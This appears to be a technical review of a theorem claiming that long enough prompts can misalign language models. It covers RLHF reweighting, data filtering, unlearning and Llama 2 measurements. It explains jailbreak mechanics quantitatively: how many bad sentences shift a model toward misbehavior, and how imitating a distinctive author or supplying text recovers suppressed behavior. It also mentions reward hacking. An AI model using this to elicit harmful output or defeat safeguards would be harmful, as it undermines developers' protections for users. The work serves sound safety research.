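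Suppose that each sentence in a prompt provides two nats of evidence for bad behavior when it is new and loses a tenth of its remaining force with every sentence that follows. The total cannot exceed 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 nats, however long the prompt is. The prompt can still overcome a deficit of one to a million, or 13.8 nats, but it takes twelve sentences to pass even odds instead of the seven needed without discounting. If the deficit is one to a trillion, or 27.6 nats, the weight on bad behavior never rises above about 0.05 percent.

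Making bad behavior rare enough would protect such a model from every prompt of this kind, whatever its length. Adding more sentences of the same sort would achieve almost nothing, so the attacker would need sentences that carry more than two nats each. A model with a persistent, distinguishable component cannot be protected this way.

A model might also ignore sentences that it detects as part of an attack. Those sentences would then provide no evidence, so repeating them would not help. The attacker would have to find bad text that the model did not detect, and neither α nor β measures how hard that is.

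All of these models are still ordinary probability distributions over texts, and prompting them is still conditioning. Unlike in the two-author machine, no choice made at the start governs the whole text. Only experiments can show how closely real models resemble either kind.

Treutlein did see some value in the theorem. People who discuss the Waluigi effect, an informal argument that training a model to play one character makes the opposite character easier to bring out, often suppose that the model infers a hidden character from its prompt. Treutlein called this a substantial assumption, but the theorem applies if it holds. Treutlein regarded the theorem as a basic and unsurprising result that formalizes this kind of argument. This assessment seems fair. The theorem makes clear that the character must never change, which the informal argument leaves unclear.

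### The defense from training sources

Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture by grouping the sources of the training text into bad and good, so that the prior weight α is the combined weight of the bad sources. The grouping is valid, but any distribution over texts can be written as a mixture, for example of texts that mention Paris and texts that do not. The theorem needs a component that stays bad after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues observe only that different sources display different behavior, which is a much weaker claim.

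Grouping sources can even create a component that improves when prompted. Suppose the ill-behaved group contains two equally common sources, one with insults in 90 percent of its sentences and the other in 30 percent. Before any prompt, the group writes insults 60 percent of the time, for an average score of −0.2. A civil sentence is seven times as likely to come from the milder source, so after a prompt of one civil sentence, the group's chance of an insult falls to 37.5 percent and its average score rises to +0.25. The group therefore violates the supremum condition.

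The group would be persistent if every source in it were, because its expected score is always a weighted average of theirs. But real sources are unlikely to be persistent. A forum known for abuse also has civil threads, and a model that had learned the forum's statistics would continue a civil thread civilly. The defense works better for narrower sources, such as a single author who is abusive in everything they write, but these have smaller weights.

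Even if the training text were an exact mixture of sources, a trained model would only approximate it. Training reduces the average prediction error, and a source that supplies a millionth of the text accounts for roughly a millionth of that error. A model could therefore predict the text very well overall and still represent that source badly, particularly after the unusual prompts an attacker would use.

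Wolf and colleagues describe their mixture as one analyzable way to model the personas in a language model, and they leave it to future work to investigate whether real models decompose this way. They also cite experiments in which they clustered embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text. Clusters are evidence that a model represents different kinds of text differently, but they do not show that a component that starts a text badly will continue badly whatever follows.

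The defense is weakest for post-trained models, which matter most for jailbreaks. Post-training pushes a model toward answers that people prefer, regardless of which source those answers resemble. It might make an ill-behaved component rarer without changing how that component behaves. The theorem would then apply with a smaller α. Or it might teach the model to recover after a bad passage, so that a component that used to stay ill-behaved now returns to good behavior. We can't determine which of these happened from the origin of the training text.

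## Prior weight: what post-training does to the ill-behaved component

On one simple account, post-training lowers α, the weight of the ill-behaved component in the unprompted model, and changes nothing else. If it lowered α to zero, Theorem 1 would no longer apply.

A softmax model can't reach exactly zero probability, but a developer would only need the prompt that is guaranteed to work to be too long for the context window. For a window of 1,000 sentences, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, log 1/α would have to reach about 1,996 nats. Wolf and colleagues estimated it at 18 to 30 nats for Meta's Llama 2 models.

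### Training as reweighting

In RLHF, the language model learns to write texts that score highly with a reward model, which is itself trained on people's judgments. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let π₀ be the model before this training, π the model after it, r(x) the reward for a text x, and λ > 0 the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximize

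E[r(x)] − λ·D_KL(π ‖ π₀), with x drawn from π.

The best possible π has an exact formula. Define

π*(x) = π₀(x)·e^(r(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = λ log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + λ log Z. When this replaces r(x) in the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel, leaving

λ log Z − λ·D_KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π = π*, so the maximum is there. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar short proof.

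Training of this kind therefore multiplies the old probability of each text by e^(r/λ) and renormalizes. As long as rewards are finite, that factor is positive, so every text that was possible before training remains possible. The penalty allows a probability of zero, but once a text is rare enough, removing the rest of its probability would increase the penalty more than the reward.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The old model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. On this reading, training adds evidence for good behavior, and a prompt can later add evidence against it, measured in the same unit.

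Suppose that texts typical of P− earn about ten points less than texts typical of P+, that rewards vary little within each component, and that λ = 0.5. Training then divides the odds for P− by e^(10/0.5) = e²⁰, or about 485 million. An α of one in a thousand falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹². But the log-odds fall by only 20 nats, which an attacker can offset with ten more sentences if each carries β = 2 nats. For ε = 0.1, the length in Theorem 1 rises from six sentences to sixteen. At β = 0.1, the same training would add 200 sentences.

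### Why training stops short of zero

A smaller penalty λ makes the reweighting stronger. With a reward gap of ten, λ would have to fall to about 0.005 to raise log 1/α to 1,996 nats, the level at which the guaranteed prompt would no longer fit in a window of 1,000 sentences.

This has a drawback. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. Such a model has an α of zero if the best text is well-behaved, but it can no longer hold a conversation. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that milder forms appear in practice as less fluent and less varied text.

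Reward models also make mistakes. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that these errors matter more as the penalty shrinks. With a small λ, training can produce texts that the reward model scores highly but people would not, a problem called reward hacking.

Rare behavior also has little effect on the average reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the gain in reward from optimal training equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. In the example above, the gain is ten times the drop in α, or about 0.01 points per text. Cutting α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ yields 99 percent of that gain, so cutting it further adds almost no reward. Many algorithms make the problem worse by training the model only on texts it writes itself. If α is 10⁻⁹, a million sampled texts have about one chance in a thousand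 of including one from P−.

Real training may therefore end far from what the formula predicts. On a safety task and a summarization task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, achieved substantially less reward than the optimum for the same KL divergence.

A hard constraint can give a behavior a probability of exactly zero. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. Its target distribution sets the probability of every text containing a curse to zero and renormalizes the rest. A developer can enforce this by discarding any answer that contains a curse. This works only as well as the developer's test for bad answers, and curse words are much easier to detect than harmful advice.

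### Rewards that change the component itself

The example with a gap of ten assumed that all texts from a component receive about the same reward. When rewards vary within a component, the formula changes the component as well as its weight.

In the two-author machine, suppose that the reward counts insults, and that each insult divides a text's relative probability by ten. The rude author's rate of insults falls from 80 percent to

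0.08/(0.08 + 0.20) = 28.6 percent,

and the polite author's rate falls from 8 percent to 0.9 percent. The rude author's weight falls too. For texts of ten sentences, the odds for the rude author drop by a factor of about 160,000.

Insults are still possible after every prompt, but no prompt can make one more than 28.6 percent likely, and the average score never falls below +0.43. Training has made the rude component mostly civil, so it no longer satisfies Definition 5 for any negative γ. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can therefore leave every bad sentence possible and still remove the persistent component that the theorem requires.

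However, developers usually reward answers to prompts rather than whole texts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write the objective as an average over a set of queries, so the reweighting formula applies to each query separately. If training reached this optimum for every possible prompt, an attacker could not use up the 20-nat penalty by lengthening the prompt, because the penalty would apply in full to the answer. Even if a jailbreak made the original model misbehave 99 percent of the time, the optimal trained model would misbehave about once in five million times after the same prompt. Only a prompt that made the original model almost perfectly certain to misbehave could overcome the penalty.

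But the training set contains a limited number of queries, and the objective does not directly constrain the model's answers to any others. An attacker can choose a prompt unlike any of them, and the model's response then depends on how training generalizes, which the formula cannot predict.

### Does training change more than the prior?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to measure this. They derived a formula for how the probability of a behavior grows with the number of examples of it in the prompt, and fitted it to models before and after post-training. For one task set against everything else, the formula is

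[ρ·a^(Kn+1) + (1−ρ)·b^(Kn+1)] / [ρ·a^(Kn) + (1−ρ)·b^(Kn)].

Here n is the number of examples and ρ is the prior probability of the task. Each example has probability a under the task's own distribution and b under the others. K measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. With ρ = 0.001, a = 0.8, b = 0.08 and K = 1, the formula gives the chance that the original two-author machine produces another insult after n insults.

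The prior ρ corresponds to α, and each example contributes K log(a/b) nats. As examples accumulate, the probability approaches a, so a is the highest probability the prompt can produce. If post-training changes only the prior, ρ should fall while a stays the same.

Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian formula on small models whose training data they controlled. They generated text from five hidden Markov models in equal shares and trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on it. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching those shares. The formula also predicted a whole curve from its first 5 percent better than the three alternatives, with a typical error of 4.9 percent of the average probability. The next best, a power law from earlier work on many-shot jailbreaking, had an error of 6.2 percent. This advantage depended on a simplification that sets some of the parameters equal. Without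 it, the Bayesian formula did worst, with an error of 18.2 percent.

They then trained the small models to favor one of the five sources. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues a model's training on chosen text, in this case text from the favored source. The prior shifted abruptly to that source after a certain amount of SFT, and larger models needed more. Small amounts of SFT changed the prior much more than the per-example probabilities. Larger amounts also lowered the probabilities the models gave to examples from the other sources, so heavy training damaged the models' knowledge of those sources.

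Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, raising the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. Arora and colleagues took the preferred texts from the favored source and the rejected texts from the other four. DPO changed the per-example probabilities for every source and even lowered them for the favored one. This is clear evidence that post-training can do more than change a prior.

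Heavier training also made the formula less accurate. For the 16-layer model, the error grew from 3 percent after the lightest SFT in the comparison to 11 percent after the heaviest, and from 5 to 12 percent with DPO. The errors of the other curves grew by about as much. Part of the increase may arise because the error is divided by the average probability, which falls when training suppresses a source.

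### From toy models to Llama

In the next test, Arora and colleagues filled long prompts with examples from six datasets and gave them to seven instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow users' instructions. The models came from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families and ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Two of the datasets tested reasoning, three tested for Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic answers to personality questions, and one contained harmful requests with compliant answers.

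All four formulas fitted about equally well, with average errors between 16.0 and 16.8 percent. A logistic curve with no Bayesian justification had the lowest error, and its small advantage over the Bayesian formula was statistically significant. Arora and colleagues concluded that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove that language models work this way.

The fits were worst for harmful requests, which matter most here. The Bayesian formula's error on that dataset was 19 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 35 percent for the 405-billion-parameter model and 121 percent for Gemma 2B. Gemma 2B's error was therefore larger than the average probability the formula is meant to describe.

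Finally, Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta made from Base by post-training. Instruct had lower fitted priors for harmful compliance and for the three bad personalities. With enough examples, the fitted weight of each behavior still approached one in both models. They took this as further evidence that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

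Their own fitted parameters fit that conclusion poorly:

| Fitted quantity | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling a for harmful compliance | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Efficiency K for harmful compliance | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Ceilings for the personality tests | 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

If post-training had changed only the prior, the two columns would be about the same. Instead, the ceiling for harmful compliance fell by more than half, while each example became more effective. On the personality tests, the ceilings rose for both the bad traits and their opposites, so Instruct apparently follows either pattern of answers more consistently than Base does.

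The lower ceiling does not prove that Instruct had lost any ability to comply, because Arora and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed opening phrase, not whether the whole answer was harmful. Instruct might comply just as often but begin its answers differently. The fits are also loose, so several combinations of parameters might describe the same curve about equally well.

These results support the view that post-training lowers the prior weight of bad behavior, and that enough examples can often reverse this. They do not show that post-training changes only the prior weight. If the lower ceiling is real, applying the theorem to harmful compliance would require a less extreme γ as well as a smaller α.

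### Leaving the knowledge out

Wolf and colleagues attribute the mixture to the sources of the training text. If they are right, a model trained without the bad sources should lack the ill-behaved component. Several groups have tried leaving specific knowledge out of the training text, mostly to protect models whose weights anyone can download. Attackers can fine-tune such models, so most of these experiments measure how much further training it takes to restore the knowledge.

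O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents from the main training set. The resulting models scored at about chance on questions that presented each answer without the alternatives, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as the post-training defenses tested for comparison could resist.

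They also attacked the models with prompts. One attack put sixteen questions with correct answers before the test question, and another added text that an algorithm had optimized to break the model's defenses. Filtering made the models more resistant to both attacks, most clearly on questions without answer choices. In terms of the mixture, examples can shift weight toward a component that answers such questions, but they cannot give that component facts it never learned.

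Filters miss things, however. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents and could produce it in the right context. They therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering made learning medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient, while document filtering made it about 30 times less efficient. The filtered model used medical words if the prompt contained them, but almost always wrongly.

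*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Even the larger amount is only about 0.01 percent of the amount of text in its original training.

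### Unlearning and its reversal

Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, has been much less durable. In experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representation of a topic, raised the fine-tuning needed from 0.10 million to only 0.15 million tokens.

Prompts can also recover supposedly unlearned knowledge without any change to the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the effect of unlearning to a shift in the model's focus away from certain key words in a question. Prompts that emphasized those words recovered about twice as much of the knowledge as sampling answers at random did. We would expect this if unlearning makes knowledge harder to reach without erasing it. The same result could occur without a persistent ill-behaved component, since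 a prompt that restores one fact may have no other effect.

### Text in the prompt as a substitute

A model can repeat a fact from its prompt even if it never learned that fact. *UnUnlearning* (2024) presents this as a general objection to controlling a model's behavior by removing knowledge. The objection applies even to exact unlearning, which leaves a model as if it had never seen the unwanted data.

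O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful text, prevented them from using the abstract. But none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

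Other papers identify the same problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine unwanted knowledge to certain parameters during training and then delete those parameters, but lists supplied text as a remaining weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a model with a search tool can look up what its training left out. Blocking the use of supplied text would also hurt legitimate users, who often want a model to work with a document they provide. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats damage to a model's ability to use supplied text as a side effect of unlearning.

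These results don't confirm Theorem 1, because a supplied abstract gives the model information to use, whereas the theorem's prompt works as evidence about which component is writing. The practical danger also differs, since an attacker who can paste in the dangerous information already has it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use a search tool without the model's help. The model may still help by explaining or combining the information.

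Filtering has worked less well against tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found them vulnerable to prompts containing a few examples. These models also weren't consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because these come from a small share of documents, while a tendency requires no precise knowledge. A model can build an insult from ordinary words, and it can learn to comply with harmful requests from text about complying with harmless ones. Most of the behaviors BEB was designed to score, such as politeness, are such tendencies, so deleting the worst sources may leave much of the behavior in place.

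## Distinguishability: how much evidence each sentence can carry

A prompt with enough evidence can offset α, however small post-training makes it, and β measures how fast that evidence builds up. Definition 2 requires each new sentence from P− to favor P− by more than β nats on average, even after a thousand earlier ones.

The definition is stricter than the proof needs, because the proof depends only on the total evidence. Suppose the ill-behaved component opens every text with a sentence that carries 30 nats of evidence, then continues exactly as P+ would after the same opening. No positive β satisfies the definition, because the second sentence carries no evidence. But the opening sentence alone turns odds of one to a million into about ten million to one.

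### Whose text, and in which direction

The definition uses the KL divergence from P− to P+ because the proof builds its prompt from text sampled from P−. The reverse divergence measures evidence for P+, which is more useful to a defender.

The KL divergence between two distributions can differ greatly depending on its direction. Suppose one author writes only insults and another insults the reader in half of their sentences. A single civil sentence rules out the first author, so the KL divergence from the second author to the first is infinite. But the first author is only twice as likely as the second to write an insult, so each insult provides log 2, or 0.69, nats of evidence. With log 1/α = 20 and ε = 0.1, Theorem 1 requires 23.7 nats, which takes 35 insults. If the definition used the opposite direction, the two authors would seem perfectly easy to tell apart.

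Because β is also an average over text from P−, it is hardly affected by prompts that P− would almost never generate. For example, the two components could be indistinguishable after a page of tax law with little effect on β. Persistence is much stricter, because it requires P− to stay ill-behaved even after that page.

### Easy and hard cases

An insulting component is easy to distinguish from a courteous one, since a single word can identify it. Components with opposite political opinions are also easy to distinguish if those opinions appear often in the text each one generates.

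A component that is courteous until a rare request arrives, and abusive from then on, is much harder to distinguish from P+. Before the request, its text matches that of P+ and carries no evidence, so no positive β satisfies Definition 2. It isn't persistent either, because it answers a courteous prompt courteously. If the request appears in one sentence in a million, only about one text in 10,000 contains it within the first hundred sentences, so the difference has little effect on the average.

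An attacker who knows the request can put it first. If both components are equally likely to write the request, it does not change their weights, but it makes the abusive sentences that follow informative. With α = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.1 and two nats per abusive sentence, the request and nine such sentences are enough, so the model is easy to misalign even though it does not meet the theorem's conditions.

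For some later theorems, Wolf and colleagues use a second definition that suits such components better. It requires them to be distinguishable after any text that ends with a bad sentence. In their test on Llama 2, the evidence was lower on neutral text and rose again after one bad sentence.

Another hard case is a component that differs from P+ only in whether its facts are true. Its style provides no evidence, so the evidence depends on how reliably P+ gets the facts right. Suppose P− always gives a wrong date, P+ gives the right one 99 times in 100, and both make the same kinds of error. Each wrong date then carries log 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence. If P+ is right only half the time, a wrong date carries 0.69 nats. On topics where P+ is nearly always wrong, the evidence almost vanishes, even if a historian could spot every error, because it depends only on how much the two components'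 probabilities differ.

Facts may also be sparse. If one sentence in fifty states a date and the components write the rest identically, the average falls from 4.6 nats per sentence to 0.09, so collecting 23.7 nats takes 258 sentences. An attacker who writes only sentences with wrong dates needs six. If the sentences without dates score zero, P− has an average score of −0.02, so the theorem also guarantees very little bad behavior in the next sentence.

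### Evidence that fades

Each sentence may carry less evidence as a prompt grows, because P+ also conditions on the earlier text. After a hundred insults, for example, P+ may assign a higher probability to another insult than it did to the first.

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues relax their condition so that the evidence in the nth sentence may shrink as β/n^η, where the decay exponent η satisfies 0 ≤ η < 1. When η = 0, each sentence carries constant evidence, as in the original definition. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives the total evidence in a prompt the same form, a power of the number of examples with an exponent below one.

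The relaxed condition works because the total still grows without limit. Consider what happens when a text doubles in length from n to 2n sentences. Each of the n new sentences carries at least β/(2n)^η nats, so together they add at least

n · β/(2n)^η = (β/2^η) · n^(1−η).

For η below 1, this amount grows with each doubling. At η = 1 it stays at β/2, so the total still passes any target eventually. For η above 1, the new sentences add at most βn^(1−η), a bound that shrinks by a constant factor with each doubling, so the total approaches a finite limit.

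The table shows the results for log 1/α = 20 and ε = 0.1, where the target is 23.7 nats. The last column uses α² in place of α, which raises the target to 43.7 nats.

| Evidence in the nth sentence (nats) | Total after n sentences | Sentences needed | Sentences needed if α is squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | 24 | 44 |
| 1/√n | about 2√n − 1.5 | 158 | 510 |
| 1/n | about ln n + 0.6 | 11 billion | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
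| 10/n² | below 16.45 | never enough | never enough |

The second row has η = 1/2. Wolf and colleagues give the total as βn^(1−η), which is √n for this row, so the prompt would need 562 sentences. The formula safely underestimates the total, because the earlier sentences carry more evidence than the last one, and the actual sum is nearly twice as large.

Rarity also gives more protection when evidence fades than when it is constant, where the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. When η is below 1, the required length grows roughly as the target raised to the power 1/(1−η). For η = 1/2, it grows as the square of the target, so reducing α lengthens the prompt much more. In the third row, where η = 1, the guarantee still holds mathematically, but the prompt would be too long for any real context window.

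In the last row, the first sentence carries ten nats, far more than in any other row, but the total stays below 16.45 nats, short of both the 23.7 nats required and the 20 needed for even odds. As with the discounted evidence described earlier, this blocks Theorem 1's argument only if α is small enough. If α were above about three in a million, 16.45 nats would be enough.

### Rarer behavior, shorter prompt

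If each sentence adds a constant amount of evidence β, the prompt length in Theorem 1 is the target divided by β. Wolf and colleagues point out that a rare behavior can therefore need a shorter prompt than a common one if the rare one is easier to recognize.

For example, mild rudeness might have a prior weight of 10⁻³ and carry 0.5 nats of evidence per sentence, because ordinary blunt writing looks similar. Vicious abuse might have a weight of 10⁻⁹ and carry two nats. For ε = 0.1, the theorem gives 22 sentences for rudeness and 13 for abuse, even though the abuse is a million times rarer. With these weights, the bound for abuse is lower as long as its β is more than 2.3 times that of rudeness. Because these lengths are upper bounds, the shortest prompt that elicits abuse might still be longer than the shortest one that elicits rudeness.

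An attacker can exploit the same trade-off within one kind of behavior, since imitating one distinctive abusive author can work better than writing generic abuse. Suppose that a hundred equally common abusive authors have a combined weight of 10⁻⁴ and that their shared traits carry one nat of evidence per sentence. The theorem then gives a prompt length of 13 sentences. Each author has a weight of only 10⁻⁶, but if one author's style raises the evidence to two nats per sentence, nine sentences are enough.

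### Does post-training raise β?

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF lowers α but raises β. Bad behavior would then be rarer in ordinary use but might be easier to elicit with a prompt. Their evidence is preliminary. They estimated β to be about five times higher for a chat model than for its pretrained counterpart, but used different prompt formats for the two.

The two-author machine shows how this could happen. Suppose training cuts the polite author's rate of insults from 8 percent to 0.8 percent, leaves the rude author's at 80 percent, and makes the rude author a thousand times rarer. An insult now multiplies the odds of the rude author by a hundred instead of ten, and the average evidence rises from 1.54 to 3.36 nats per sentence. For ε = 0.1, the prompt length guaranteed to work falls from seven sentences to six, even though the model is far more polite in ordinary use.

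If every text from a component earns the same reward, reweighting changes α but not β. If the reward penalizes each insult, as in the earlier example where the rude author's rate fell to 28.6 percent, the average evidence drops from 1.54 nats to 0.77. The conjecture therefore does not follow from the math of RLHF. It would be most plausible if post-training mainly made P+ more uniform and barely changed P−, perhaps because text from P− was too rare to appear in training.

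Experiments on much simpler models give the idea some indirect support. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, trained small networks to predict labels that follow simple rules, then trained them further under controlled conditions. The data in this second stage shifted the networks' prior, while the training objective changed how sharp their predictions were. Sharper predictions can raise β. For example, squaring and rescaling both authors' probabilities in the original two-author machine raises the evidence from 1.54 to 4.38 nats per sentence. However, the networks learned number rules, and Li and colleagues did not measure β.

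The curves that Arora and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B Base and Instruct do not settle the question. The evidence in an example depends on both the efficiency K and the ceiling a, and for harmful compliance Instruct had a higher K but a lower a than Base. In their toy models, K also generally increased with the length of each example, so a change of format can look like a change in the model.

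A better test would give the same bad text, in the same format, to a model before and after post-training, and track the log-odds of the bad behavior as the text grew. Under the theorem's assumptions, with constant evidence per sentence, the log-odds follow on average a straight line that starts near −log(1/α) and has a slope equal to that evidence. A line that started lower and rose more steeply after post-training would support the conjecture. Parallel lines would mean that only α had changed, and a flatter line after post-training would count against the conjecture.

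Wolf and colleagues also suggest that a higher β might explain an earlier finding that some undesired behaviors became more common with more RLHF. This seems doubtful for behavior that appears without a long prompt, because β affects how quickly a prompt shifts the mixture weights. More bad behavior before any such prompt would point to a higher α or a worse component.

### Can a defender lower β?

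A defender might try to make the two components assign the same probabilities to prompts and differ only in their answers. An attacker's prompt would then carry no evidence, and the weight of P− would stay at α.

The mixture leaves little room for this, because it is a distribution over whole texts and does not distinguish prompts from answers. An attacker can put a bad answer into the next prompt, where it counts as evidence like any other sentence. If the components' expected scores differ by g after some prompt, their next sentence must carry at least g²/2 nats of evidence on average. This lower bound follows from an inequality that Hutter uses to compare predictors in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*. In the two-author machine, g is 1.44, so the bound is 1.04 nats, below the actual 1.54.

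The evidence per sentence can therefore shrink to zero only if P+ comes to score like P− on text from P−. In the earlier case, where the nth sentence carries 10/n² nats, the 45th sentence carries less than 0.005 nats on average, so the components' scores differ by less than 0.1 after at least one 44-sentence prompt from P−. A persistent P− is still ill-behaved after that prompt, so P+ must be nearly as bad, and the model misbehaves even though P− may never have gained much weight. A misaligning prompt therefore exists in this case, although Theorem 1's argument doesn't prove it.

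The same reasoning works without any assumption about β. Hutter proved that if a component with weight α writes a text, its KL divergences from the whole mixture, summed over the text, are at most log 1/α on average. This holds because the mixture gives every text at least α times the component's probability, so the log-likelihood ratio of component to mixture is at most log 1/α. If log 1/α = 20, some prompt shorter than 4,000 sentences must bring the model's score to within 0.1 of that of P−. Otherwise, each of the first 4,000 sentences would contribute more than 0.005 nats, and the total would exceed 20.

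This extends the earlier result, which covered a component that writes only bad sentences, to every persistent component. Distinguishability again shortens the prompt that the guarantee requires, here from nearly 4,000 sentences to 24 when each sentence carries one nat of evidence. Lowering β could still help a defender if it made the required prompt too long for the context window.

All of this assumes an attacker can supply any text. Chat systems mark which words come from the user and which from the model. If attackers can write only the user's part, the two components could give identical probabilities to everything a user might write and still answer differently. The user's words would then carry no evidence about which component was answering, although any bad answers the model had already given would. Marking the speakers would protect the model only if it treated a bad answer quoted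 by a user differently from one it had given itself.

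## What was measured in Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tried to estimate α and β for a real model, Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta post-trained with RLHF. They couldn't extract P− from it because a trained model's components aren't labeled, so they fine-tuned Llama models to behave badly and used those as stand-ins for P−.

### Building the stand-ins

The training text came from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* by Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), which covers more than 100 opinions, personality traits and goals. For each of these, Wolf and colleagues had 500 statements of the desired kind and 500 of the undesired kind. They fine-tuned each stand-in on 450 statements of one kind using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

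To check the method, the researchers trained a good and a bad version of each of two first-generation LLaMA models and tested which version gave a statement the higher probability. This test classified every statement about agreeableness and immigration correctly. It was less accurate for some other behaviors. For example, with the 7-billion-parameter versions, it classified 80 percent of statements about a desire to acquire data correctly.

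The statements are single sentences, but a stand-in for P− has to keep misbehaving through a long text, so Wolf and colleagues joined the statements in groups of three. In some experiments they separated the statements with line breaks, and in others with the markers that Llama 2 chat uses to separate the user's turns from its own.

### Twenty nats per sentence

The first experiment measured β for agreeableness. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on disagreeable statements separated by line breaks and used the result as P−. They used the original chat model, which already behaved well, as P+. P− generated prompts of various lengths and, after each one, 64 continuations of eight tokens. Wolf and colleagues then averaged the log-likelihood ratio between the two models.

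The divergence stayed between about 20 and 30 nats, so they took 20 as β and 30 as its upper counterpart, β′. Most of these sentences are longer than eight tokens, and KL divergence can't decrease as a continuation gets longer, so 20 nats is if anything too low for a whole sentence. They also estimated that the variance of the total evidence grows by at most σ² = 50 per sentence.

| Quantity | Agreeableness, first experiment | Range reported overall |
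|---|---|---|
| log 1/α | not measured | 18 to 30 |
| β | 20 | 5 to 20 |
| β′/β | 1.5 | 2 to 3 |
| σ/β | 0.35 | 0.35 to 1 |

The paper's reported range for β′/β does not include its own figure for agreeableness. Its theorems use β′ to limit the evidence for P+ in text generated by P+, but the paper measures β′ on text generated by P−, and the two values can differ greatly.

If these numbers describe the components of the chat model, very short prompts are enough to misalign it. For ε = 0.1, Theorem 1 gives a prompt length of two to seven sentences across the reported ranges of α and β. With β = 20, σ² = 50 and log 1/α = 30, Theorem 5 guarantees that a randomly drawn text of eleven sentences misaligns the model at least 95 percent of the time.

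### Reading α and β off a curve

In the second experiment, Wolf and colleagues used the chat model in place of the whole mixture P. They prompted it with text from a stand-in for the mixture's bad component and measured how fast its answers came to resemble the stand-in's.

The method relies on the posterior weight w of P−. After a prompt s, a mixture gives every continuation at least w times the probability that P− gives it. The KL divergence of P− from the mixture is therefore at most log 1/w. For the prompts that the theorem provides, this leads to

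D_KL( P−(· | s) ‖ P(· | s) ) < log(1 + e^(log 1/α − β|s|)),

where |s| is again the number of sentences. For short prompts, the right-hand side is close to log 1/α − β|s|. On a graph this is a straight line with a height of log 1/α at zero and a downward slope of β. It flattens out near zero once |s| passes (log 1/α)/β.

The measured divergence was roughly linear over the first three sentences. Wolf and colleagues fitted a line to these points and found that (log 1/α)/β was about three, which predicts that the model will lose its alignment after about three sentences.

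To test this, they took ten prompts from the stand-in and sampled 32 answers from the chat model after each sentence. They classified each answer by hand as good or bad, judging only its first sentence. After one sentence of the prompt, every answer was still good. The share of good answers then fell at about the predicted prompt length, along a curve resembling the reversed sigmoid of equation 8. Putting an aligning prompt (an instruction to behave well) before the bad text delayed the fall by about one sentence.

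Behavior Expectation Bounds repeated the measurements on the pretrained Llama 2 13B, which has had no post-training. This model began to give bad answers after a single sentence, and its fitted β was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. The chat model's β would then be between 5 and 10, at most half of the 20 nats from the first experiment.

### A true mixture would give a different curve

Wolf and colleagues caution that the fitted values are approximate, because the stand-in is not a real component of the chat model and the inequality is only an upper bound. Another problem is that, for short prompts, a true mixture's curve can lie far below that bound and would have a different shape.

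Suppose that α = e⁻³⁰ and that every sentence drawn from P− carries exactly ten nats of evidence, so (log 1/α)/β is again three. Before any prompt, nearly all of the model's probability comes from P+, so the divergence of P− from the model is almost the same as its divergence from P+, which is ten nats, not 30. It stays near ten until the weight shifts from P+ to P−.

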